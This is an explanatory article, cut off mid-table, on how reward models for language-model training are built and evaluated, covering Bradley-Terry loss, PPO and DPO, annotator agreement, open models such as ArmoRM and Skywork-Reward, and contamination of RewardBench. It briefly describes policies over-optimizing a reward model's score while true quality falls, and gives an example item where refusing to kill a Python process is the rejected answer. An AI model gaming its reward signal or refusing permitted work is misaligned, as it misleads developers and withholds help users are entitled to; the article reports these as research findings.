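# Open reward models and how academic researchers evaluate them

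## What a reward model is and how its accuracy is measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score meant to reflect how much people would prefer that answer. Developers use these scores to train language models. They collect people's judgments about which of two answers is better, fit the reward model to those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

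The companies that first applied RLHF to language models mostly kept their reward models private. From about 2023, universities, nonprofits and some companies began to release reward models, and then benchmarks to compare them. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best known benchmark, RewardBench, which was developed at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit laboratory. These benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, which is how often a reward model ranks the better answer first. But developers want reward models so they can train policies with them, and researchers don't yet know how well accuracy predicts the quality of those policies.

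### From comparisons to a score

The basic data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a pair from Anthropic's public data in which a user asks for a singer's home address. One answer refuses, and the other gives an address and warns that it may be out of date. The annotator chose the refusal.

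Laboratories often collect many pairs at once by having people rank several answers to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early family of models trained to follow instructions. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are so alike that when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by keeping every pair from one prompt in the same training step.

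To turn pairs into scores, most researchers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952; *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) still describes it as the default. Suppose each item has a hidden strength p, a positive number. The probability that a judge picks item A over item B is then p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network can also output negative numbers, so researchers write the strength as p = e^r, a step that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) spells out, and the Bradley-Terry model becomes:

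P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

In its classical use, the formula assigns a number to each competitor on a fixed list. Chatbot leaderboards built on users' votes still work that way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a reward model's task is harder because it has to predict scores for answers that no judge has compared. The network must therefore compute r from the text itself.

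Training makes the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

If a chosen answer scores 1.2 and a rejected answer scores 0.2, the gap is 1.0, the formula gives a preference probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Swapping the two scores lowers the probability to 0.27 and raises the loss to 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability, so it is 0.73 for the pair in the wrong order and 0.27 for the pair in the right order. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on training.

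| Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap | Preference probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 6.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

A reward model is nearly always a converted language model. An ordinary language model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers, its final hidden state, and an output layer turns that list into one value for every token (word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. To build a reward model, developers replace the output layer with a linear layer that computes a single number, a weighted sum of the values in the hidden state. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave this new layer random starting weights, then adjusted them by training on the comparisons. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning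 and Human Feedback* (2023) mentions variants in which developers removed some of the base model's layers or froze some of its parameters. The reward model can also differ in size from the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, partly to save computing power and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

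### Why the raw scores of two reward models do not compare

The third row of the table adds 5 to both scores, and nothing else changes. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so the training data cannot determine the zero point of the scale. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences between answers if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x). Two such functions also lead to the same best policy under the usual training objective.

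The shift can differ from prompt to prompt, so the loss does not fix how an answer to one prompt should score against an answer to another. Developers choose a zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with example answers their contractors wrote. A score of 3 from one reward model and a score of −1 from another may therefore represent the same judgment of the same answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". Because of this problem, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, converted each model's scores into ranks before comparing them to test whether reward models favour text from their own base model.

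Doubling the scores, however, as in the last row of the table, raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88 while leaving the order of the two answers unchanged. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair identically and still predict quite different probabilities.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights. Developers can also train on the winning answers later, which is called rejection sampling.

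Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does change the weights. It is a reinforcement learning algorithm: the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Then the cycle repeats with fresh answers from the adjusted policy. Developers nearly always subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so the reward that PPO maximizes is:

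r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the current policy, π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05, so an answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.15 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model saw in training.

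Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning, by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues designed it to work without a separate reward model, but in practice developers often use one to label the pairs. They sample answers from the current policy, score them with the reward model, mark a high scorer as chosen and a low scorer as rejected, and run DPO on the result.

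A policy trained with DPO also contains a reward model of a kind. Rafailov and colleagues began with the penalized objective above and worked out which policy would maximize it:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the starting probability of each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

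r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible. But Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO uses the remaining terms in the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the linear layer's scores. An answer's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. If training has made one answer 20 times as likely and left the other's probability unchanged, then with β = 0.05 their rewards differ by 0.15, and the probability that the first answer is preferred is 0.54.

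This was convenient for benchmarks, since many more developers had released DPO-trained chat models than reward models with a linear layer. Lambert and colleagues could test the two kinds side by side if the DPO model's developer had also published its starting model, because the formula needs probabilities from both the trained model and the starting model.

### Accuracy and over-optimization

Accuracy is the share of test items on which the reward model scores the chosen answer above every rejected one. With two answers per item, random scoring gives 50 percent. Most of the items Malik and colleagues use have one correct answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the chance level on those items to 25 percent. An accuracy of 60 percent is therefore 10 points above chance on two-answer items and 35 points above chance on four-answer items.

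Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a chosen answer that wins by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by 10. Calibration is a stricter check. When the gap between two scores implies a probability of 0.73 that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, they should prefer it 73 percent of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports this check for Anthropic's reward models. Those trained only on comparisons of helpfulness were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. Accuracy dropped when the test was limited to pairs in which both answers scored high. This is a problem for training with the scores, because a policy that improves will produce more and more of these pairs.

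Over-optimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization policies against one reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse even though the reward model still predicted that people would prefer them. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The reward model had learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries, and the policy had moved outside it. A test set of fixed pairs can't detect this problem, because its answers don't change as the policy does.

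### The ceiling that annotators set

Older test sets also limited how accurate a reward model could appear, because researchers took them from the same pools of human comparisons that they used for training, and people disagree about which answer is better. Lambert and colleagues put this ceiling at 60 to 70 percent for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and OpenAI's summarization data. They cite Wang and colleagues, who report annotator agreement of about 0.6 to 0.7 and mention that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time.

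Each test pair treats one person's choice as the correct answer, so where people often disagree, even a reward model with flawless judgment will be marked wrong on some pairs. The measured accuracies are consistent with this. The larger reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained matched labelers' choices between news summaries 66.5 percent of the time, and the labelers matched one another 66.9 percent of the time. For InstructGPT, labelers agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons, while the reward models reached 72.4 percent on the labelers they were trained on and 69.6 percent on others. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports about 65 percent for a 1.3-billion-parameter model independently retrained on the summarization data.

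The rate at which two annotators agree is the lowest possible ceiling on a reward model's accuracy. Suppose two annotators agree 63 percent of the time. If all annotators agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, no reward model can have an expected accuracy above 63 percent. If every annotator is equally likely to make a mistake on every pair, 63 percent agreement means that each picks the better answer about 75.5 percent of the time (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63), and a perfect reward model would reach 75.5 percent. Real data probably fall between these two cases, so the range of 60 to 70 percent is a rule of thumb.

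Wang and colleagues found signs that some human labels are nearly arbitrary and others are mistakes. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each with the pairs in a different random order, and averaged the ten models' score gaps between the chosen and rejected answers. For about a quarter of the training pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. Many other pairs had an average near zero, including a request for a running routine where both answers are clarifying questions, one about the kind of running and the other about the kind of program. The researchers then had GPT-4 label held-out pairs. Its label matched the human label on 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gap, 54.4 percent of those near zero, and 16.4 percent of the 500 with the most negative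 gap. GPT-4 may share biases with the ten reward models, so these figures do not prove that the human labels were wrong. But when the researchers flipped the labels of the most suspect training pairs, new reward models did better on the validation set, which suggests that many of those labels were mistakes.

The ceiling depends on what annotators judge and how. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65 percent of the time when they gave one overall verdict. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. *DMoERM* (2024) puts the usual range of agreement at 60 to 75 percent and reports more consistent verdicts when annotators first scored qualities such as readability and logic. In *TaP* (2025), agreement among people was nearly 80 percent on a sample of 300 prompts. Some disagreement remains under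 any protocol. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes some preferences as "inherently ill-defined or non-universal" even after careful annotation.

When the highest achievable accuracy is low, good and mediocre reward models score within a few percentage points of each other, which makes them hard to compare. Lambert and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of responses with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in code or a false statement, where a good reward model should be right every time.

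For a long time, outsiders had little chance to make such comparisons, because a reward model is an intermediate product that chatbot users never see. Outsiders need its weights to score answers with it, and its preference data to retrain it or look for biases in the labels. If they have neither, they can study only the finished policy, in which the reward model's faults are mixed with those of the base model and the training algorithm. Lambert and colleagues called RLHF "a necessary but opaque tool" for this reason, and they left the scores of private companies' reward models out of their paper because no one could reproduce them. OpenAI had released its 64,832 summary comparisons in 2020 and Anthropic later published its dialogue data, but a wider supply of open reward models came only after larger and more varied public preference datasets appeared, such as UltraFeedback in 2023.

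## Open reward models from UltraRM to Skywork-Reward

### Where the preference labels came from

The early public datasets were based on human preferences. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports 118,263 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which crowdworkers picked the better of two replies from an assistant. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) used votes on comments from 18 question-and-advice forums on Reddit instead of hired annotators. It treated the comment with more votes as the better answer only if it was posted later, so its lead couldn't come from having had more time to collect votes. The full dataset has about 385,000 pairs. Cui and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winner had more than twice the loser's score, and took at most five pairs from any post, which left 198,556.

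Cui and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used GPT-4 instead of human annotators for their own dataset, UltraFeedback. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool included large and small models from the same families, so that one family's writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. GPT-4 read all four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving a written reason. This produced 255,864 rated answers and 340,025 comparison pairs.

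Nectar, from the University of California, Berkeley, also relies on GPT-4. It has about 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, which GPT-4 ranked from best to worst. Each ranking gives 21 pairs, or about 3.8 million in total.

Nvidia went back to human raters in 2024 for HelpSteer2, which has only about 10,000 pairs. Annotators rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) notes that this small dataset helped produce Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the previous leader on RewardBench.

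With GPT-4, a university could afford to label hundreds of thousands of answers. But a reward model trained on these labels learns to predict GPT-4's judgments, so it predicts people's preferences only to the extent that GPT-4's judgments match them.

### The first open models

Researchers at AI2, the University of Southern California and Zhejiang University built PairRM (2023) on DeBERTa-v3-large, a text-encoding model with about 0.4 billion parameters. They trained it on a mixture of public comparisons that included Anthropic's. PairRM takes a prompt and two answers as input and estimates which answer is better, rather than scoring each answer separately. Choosing the best of 16 answers by comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, whereas an ordinary reward model computes 16 scores.

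Models that read both answers can also be sensitive to the order of the answers. Cui and colleagues found this in SteamSHP, a model from the builders of SHP. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, SteamSHP picked the right answer 72.0 percent of the time when that answer came first and 38.8 percent when it came second, so Cui and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

UltraRM-13B, which Cui and colleagues released with UltraFeedback, gives each answer its own score. They started from Meta's Llama 2 13B and trained on 749,702 pairs: the 340,025 from UltraFeedback, the filtered SHP pairs, Anthropic's helpfulness data and 92,858 pairs from OpenAI's summarization data. They changed the Bradley-Terry loss by adding a margin m, which is larger when the annotator rated the two answers further apart:

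loss = log(1 + e^(m − (r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

When the margin m is 0, this is the ordinary loss, and a score gap of 1.0 gives a loss of 0.31. When m is 1, the same gap gives a loss of 0.69, so training pushes the two scores apart more strongly. Cui and colleagues scaled the margins to between 0 and 1, and used m = 0 for datasets that record only which answer was preferred.

UltraRM matched human choices 71.0 percent of the time on average across four test sets. The best earlier open model with results on all four averaged 60.1 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates UltraRM's advantage, because its training data included material from three of the four sources. It had not trained on OpenAI's WebGPT data, in which people compared answers to questions that a model had researched on the web. UltraRM scored 65.2 percent there, against 62.6 percent for the best open rival. A version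 trained only on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, scored 65.1 percent, so adding about 410,000 human-judged pairs made almost no difference on this test.

How GPT-4 gave its ratings mattered more. When Cui and colleagues replaced the average of the four ratings with a single overall score from GPT-4, accuracy on WebGPT fell to 62.0 percent. It isn't clear whether using a single score caused the drop, because GPT-4 had also given the overall scores one answer at a time, without seeing the other three answers.

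Berkeley's Starling-RM (2023) used Nectar's full rankings. The 7-billion-parameter version started from Llama 2 7B Chat, and a later version started from Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. The training objective extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two answers to seven. It takes the probability that the top answer wins against all seven, multiplies it by the probability that the second answer wins against the remaining six, and continues down the list:

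P(ranking) = e^r₁/(e^r₁ + … + e^r₇) × e^r₂/(e^r₂ + … + e^r₇) × …

With only two answers, this becomes the Bradley-Terry formula again.

A team at Tsinghua, the University of Illinois and partner institutions built Eurus-RM-7B (2024) to make reward models better at reasoning. They started from a Mistral 7B model that they had already tuned on reasoning tasks. They trained it on UltraFeedback, a small safety dataset and UltraInteract, their own collection of about 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect steps in mathematics, coding and logic problems. For the UltraInteract pairs, they added a second term to the Bradley-Terry loss that pushes the score of each correct answer above zero and the score of each incorrect answer below it. The Bradley-Terry loss alone can't do this because it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

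### ArmoRM

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argued that preference pairs discard information, because two answers rated 1 and 5 produce the same label as two answers rated 2 and 3. A single score also doesn't show whether an answer scored well because it was helpful or because it was long. The researchers, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, therefore built ArmoRM to predict 19 separate ratings and then combine them.

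They began with a Llama 3 8B reward model that other researchers had already trained on preference pairs, and froze its weights. They replaced its single output with a linear layer that had 19 outputs, one for each kind of rating in eight public datasets. Five of the 19 kinds are from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, five are from UltraFeedback, and five concern code, such as its style and readability. The rest include one for safety and several for overall quality. The researchers rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1 and trained the layer to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and the ratings. No answer had all 19 ratings, so the loss skipped the missing ones. Because they trained only the final layer, this step was a linear regression that ran on an ordinary processor.

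The datasets share some rating categories, such as helpfulness, which appears in both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The researchers kept the two helpfulness ratings as separate outputs because 200 annotators in the United States rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, following different instructions.

To rank answers, ArmoRM has to combine the 19 ratings into one number. Fixed weights would work badly because safety matters a great deal for a request about weapons and very little for a mathematics problem. The researchers therefore trained a gating network, a small neural network that reads the frozen model's hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to one. The network doesn't see the answer, so every answer to a given prompt gets the same weights. The researchers trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets with about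 a million pairs in total.

Most of the 19 ratings rose with verbosity, so any weighted average of them would have favoured long answers. Before combining the ratings, the researchers subtracted a share of the predicted verbosity rating from each:

R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · (rᵢ(x, y) − λᵢ · r_verbosity(x, y))

Here gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gating network gives to rating i for prompt x. The researchers chose each λᵢ so that the corrected rating had zero rank correlation with verbosity across the answers in UltraFeedback. Suppose λ is 0.2 for helpfulness. A long answer with a helpfulness rating of 0.80 and a verbosity rating of 0.70 gets a corrected rating of 0.66. A short answer with ratings of 0.75 and 0.30 gets 0.69, so it ranks higher.

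This correction removes the correlation only on average over one dataset, so ArmoRM can still favour length on other kinds of prompts. It also penalizes extra length when people want more detail, because λᵢ is the same for every prompt.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with the same Llama 3 8B backbone scored 83.6 and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model scored 89.3. Wang, Xiong and colleagues attribute the gain to the ratings and the gating network but didn't test the two separately. The data may also explain part of the gain. They trained the gating network on 80,000 pairs from OpenAI's step-by-step mathematics labels, and RewardBench's mathematics items come from the same project. ArmoRM scored 97.3 on reasoning, compared with 86.4 for the Bradley-Terry model.

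ArmoRM's scores are also on an unusual scale. *reward-lens* (2026), a study of the internal workings of reward models, measured typical score gaps between chosen and rejected answers of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for a Skywork model. ArmoRM's gaps are small because its score is a weighted average of ratings between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers multiplied this score by a learned factor that started at 100. A developer who replaced a Skywork model with ArmoRM in a PPO run without adjusting the KL penalty would make the penalty about a hundred times as strong relative to the reward.

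### Skywork-Reward

Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, released Skywork-Reward in 2024. Liu and colleagues made few changes to the model and put most of their effort into choosing the data. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B with the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

They started with seven public datasets containing about 378,000 pairs, of which 93 percent came from the four Magpie datasets. Magpie generates prompts without human writers. Developers give a chat model only the opening marker of a user's message, and the model fills in a plausible request. A model then writes five answers to each request, ArmoRM scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become the chosen and rejected ones.

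To reduce Magpie's share, Liu and colleagues ranked its pairs by the average score ArmoRM gave the two answers. They kept the top 30 percent in mathematics and in coding, and the top 10 percent of everything else. ArmoRM often rated the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those of 70-billion-parameter Llama models. They considered this a fault in ArmoRM and manually subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores and 0.05 from those of an older 70-billion-parameter model.

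For safety, Liu and colleagues used WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts with refusals and compliant answers. A refusal is the chosen answer for a harmful prompt and the rejected answer for a harmless one. Training on all of the deliberately deceptive prompts damaged the model's general judgment more than it improved safety, so they kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their model already ranked correctly.

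| Source | Pairs | Who chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |
| Total | 81,973 | |

ArmoRM, a university's reward model, therefore supplied 73 percent of the labels used to train Skywork-Reward, a company's product. People supplied 17 percent. Many of the ratings that ArmoRM learned from had in turn come from OpenAI's GPT-4.

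Liu and colleagues compared their selection with Preference 700K, a public mixture of about 700,000 pairs from eight sources. They trained the same two base models on each:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench | Gemma 2 27B on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| All 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| The selected 80,000 | 92.5 | 93.8 |

The smallest dataset produced the best models, which they present as evidence that quality matters more than quantity, but most of the improvement came from switching to different sources. Moving from Preference 700K to the unfiltered 378,000 pairs added 4.9 and 4.5 points, and filtering those pairs added another 0.7 and 1.2. Developers can therefore discard nearly four-fifths of these pairs without losing accuracy on RewardBench.

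Changing the loss function didn't help either. Liu and colleagues tried seven alternatives on the 27B model, and none beat the Bradley-Terry loss's 93.8, though several came within half a point. A loss that treats each answer separately and ignores the difference between the two did by far the worst, at 87.6. It has the same form as the term the Eurus team added to the Bradley-Terry loss, so that term doesn't seem to work well as a replacement for it.

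After the release, Liu and colleagues refined the data further and reached 96.8 on RewardBench with the 27B model. They decided not to publish that version yet because they couldn't tell whether the higher score meant a better training signal or only a closer fit to the benchmark.

### The overlap with RewardBench

While Liu and colleagues were preparing their paper, the RewardBench team told them that their training data shared prompts with the benchmark. Nathan Lambert, the first author of RewardBench, published the evidence as natolambert in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. His script searched for runs of 7 to 13 words that appeared in prompts from both datasets. Some matches were plainly the same prompt, such as a request for a "20 Questions" game about the user's personality.

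Of RewardBench's 2,985 test prompts, 673 had a match, including 233 math problems and 297 coding problems in six programming languages. The script flagged 5,402 training prompts.

Nearly all of these came from Magpie Ultra, whose prompts were generated by Llama 3.1 405B, and Lambert wrote that he would never have expected a Magpie dataset to be contaminated. He thought it likely that Meta had trained Llama on some of the prompts and that the model then reproduced them when asked to invent a user's request. Some of RewardBench's prompts came from older test sets that had borrowed from Alpaca, a popular training dataset, so Meta could have trained on them without training on RewardBench itself.

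Skywork reports in the dataset's new description that it removed 4,957 pairs from the Magpie Ultra portion to make version 0.2. The same script still flagged 445 training prompts, which matched 460 RewardBench prompts. Liu and colleagues considered the remaining matches probably harmless.

They then retrained both models on the cleaned data. Both overall scores rose, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8B model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27B model. If the overlap had inflated the original scores, they should have fallen. However, the 8B model lost 1.1 points on ordinary chat, and the 27B model lost 1.5 on the harder chat items. Removing every remaining match as well left the results almost unchanged.

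One reason may be that only the prompts overlapped. Llama had written new answers and ArmoRM had labelled them, so the training data didn't contain RewardBench's own answers or labels. Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflict with RewardBench's, but they didn't check this. The increases are also small enough to come from chance differences between training runs, especially as the retraining used a new validation set to decide when to stop. The retraining is good evidence that the overlap didn't put Skywork-Reward at the top of the leaderboard, but it can't show that overlap is harmless in general.

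Other datasets had the same problem. Liu and colleagues ran the script on Preference 700K and flagged 15,349 prompts, which matched 800 RewardBench prompts. In Nectar, they flagged 2,394 prompts, which matched 381 RewardBench prompts. Developers had used both datasets to train other models on the leaderboard.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that, by 2025, 16 of the top 20 open models on RewardBench were either derived from the same base model or trained on very similar data. Skywork's researchers concluded that open reward models had hardly progressed since September 2024 because good preference data was scarce.

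The Skywork-Reward-V2 researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking. In the first of two stages, which covered about a million pairs, human annotators verified a small set using search engines, code execution and other language models. The researchers trained a reward model, tested it on the verified pairs and used the results to decide how many similar unverified pairs to retrieve. They retrieved eight for each wrong prediction and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, for each correct prediction with probability p, so a correct prediction with probability 0.73 led to three. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-verified examples as a guide. The researchers repeated this cycle eight times.

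In the second stage, people did no labelling. A pair could keep its existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. As a further check, the researchers used a separate reward model trained only on the human-verified pairs.

Their experiments suggest that the human work was essential. Filtering with language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points. In another test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved it by 0.4 points, while those who also had guidelines for each prompt and the full set of tools improved it by 3.2. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. In an early version of the project, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

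The company released eight models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The highest scorer is an experimental 8B model that was also trained on pairs from the 14 million discarded ones, with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. It averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model.

In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang, the first author of HelpSteer2, found such large gains on every benchmark at once hard to believe. He pointed out that Skywork had published the data for its first models but not for these, so outsiders couldn't search it for test items. He therefore looked for indirect evidence in JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions with checkable answers. Its 154 knowledge questions all tell the model to repeat its final answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the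 repeated letters, which shouldn't affect which answer is correct.

The experimental model's accuracy fell from 80.5 to 66.9 percent, while four other Skywork models of the same size lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. After the change, the experimental model was less accurate than the standard 8B model, which had trained on the same 26 million pairs but not the swapped ones. This suggests that the experimental model learned something about the format of JudgeBench's questions from the extra data. Wang says the test isn't definitive, and it covers only one part of one benchmark. The test gives little reason to doubt the standard 8B model, whose loss of 4.6 points was the smallest of the five.

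Wang also complained that the paper didn't use the reward models to train a policy. The paper's current version adds RLHF runs and a human evaluation in an appendix.

### The open models of 2026

Researchers were still using the 2024 models heavily in 2026. In July 2026, Ghazaryan and Dönmez checked download counts on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for the reward models in their paper *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). The two most downloaded were ArmoRM and the 8B Skywork-Reward trained on the cleaned data.

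In September 2026, Wang, He and colleagues at Tsinghua, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the University of Illinois released the reward model DRM, described in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). They argue that a single score hides disagreement, since people can reasonably judge the same answer differently. DRM reads an answer with a frozen Llama 3 8B reward model, then gradually turns random noise into a set of ratings. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible ratings. Developers can average them into an ordinary score or use a cautious estimate from the low end.

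DRM's developers trained one version on the 569,000 rated answers used to train ArmoRM, and the other on 273,000 preference pairs that AI2 had assembled for its Tülu 3 models. With the same data and backbone, DRM matched or beat ArmoRM's design. Its developers describe it as approaching GPT-4o. In Skywork's own tests, Skywork-Reward-V2's 8B models beat GPT-4o by at least 8 points on average. The 2025 Skywork models are still ahead on published benchmark scores, with about a hundred times as much training data.

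| Model | Builder | Base model | Training data | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | AI2 (nonprofit) and universities | DeBERTa-v3-large | Public comparisons | Weights, code |
| UltraRM-13B | Tsinghua, with other universities and companies | Llama 2 13B | 749,702 pairs | Weights, data |
| Starling-RM | UC Berkeley (university) | Llama 2 7B, Yi-34B | Nectar, about 183,000 rankings | Weights, data |
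| Eurus-RM-7B | Tsinghua, Illinois and partners | Mistral 7B | UltraInteract, UltraFeedback and safety data | Weights, data |
| ArmoRM | Illinois and Wisconsin (universities) | Llama 3 8B | 569,000 rated answers, about 1 million pairs | Weights, code; data already public |
| Skywork-Reward | Skywork AI (company) | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B | 81,973 pairs | Weights, data |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Skywork AI (company) | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen3 | 26 million pairs | Weights |
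| DRM | Tsinghua, Hong Kong and Illinois (universities) | Llama 3 8B | 569,000 rated answers or 273,000 pairs | Weights, code; data already public |

Lambert could find the overlap in Skywork's first dataset only because the company had published it. The RewardBench leaderboard then flagged the models known to have trained on that data. Zhilin Wang worries that such flags give developers a reason to keep their data private, because those who publish nothing can't be caught in the same way. He proposes that leaderboards label every model as open-source, open-weight or closed, and that some benchmarks keep their test items secret.

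## RewardBench, the first public comparison of reward models

Lambert's search for shared prompts mattered because developers were by then using RewardBench as the standard test of reward models. Before RewardBench, they had no common test. UltraFeedback and Nectar had no test sets, so developers usually measured accuracy on older collections of human comparisons, where disagreement between annotators kept every score low.

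Ai2 launched the benchmark on March 20, 2024, with the blog post *RewardBench*, which ranked more than 30 models and placed Berkeley's Starling-RM-34B first. By the second version of their paper, Lambert and colleagues had tested more than 80 models, and ArmoRM led. They also released the score each model gave to each answer so that others could study the errors.

### What the items look like

RewardBench has 2,985 items in four sections, and each item is a preference pair. The items in this table are invented, but they follow the benchmark's design:

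| Section | Items | Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Suggest three day trips from Lisbon. | Three towns, with a reason to visit each | One vague sentence about Portugal |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Name three rivers in France. | "The Seine, the Loire and the Rhône." | A polished description of three rivers in Spain |
| Safety | 740 | How do I kill a Python process? | The command that stops the program | A refusal to help with killing |
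| Reasoning | 1,431 | Write a function that checks whether a and b are less than 0.5 apart. | Returns abs(a − b) < 0.5 | Returns a − b < 0.5 |

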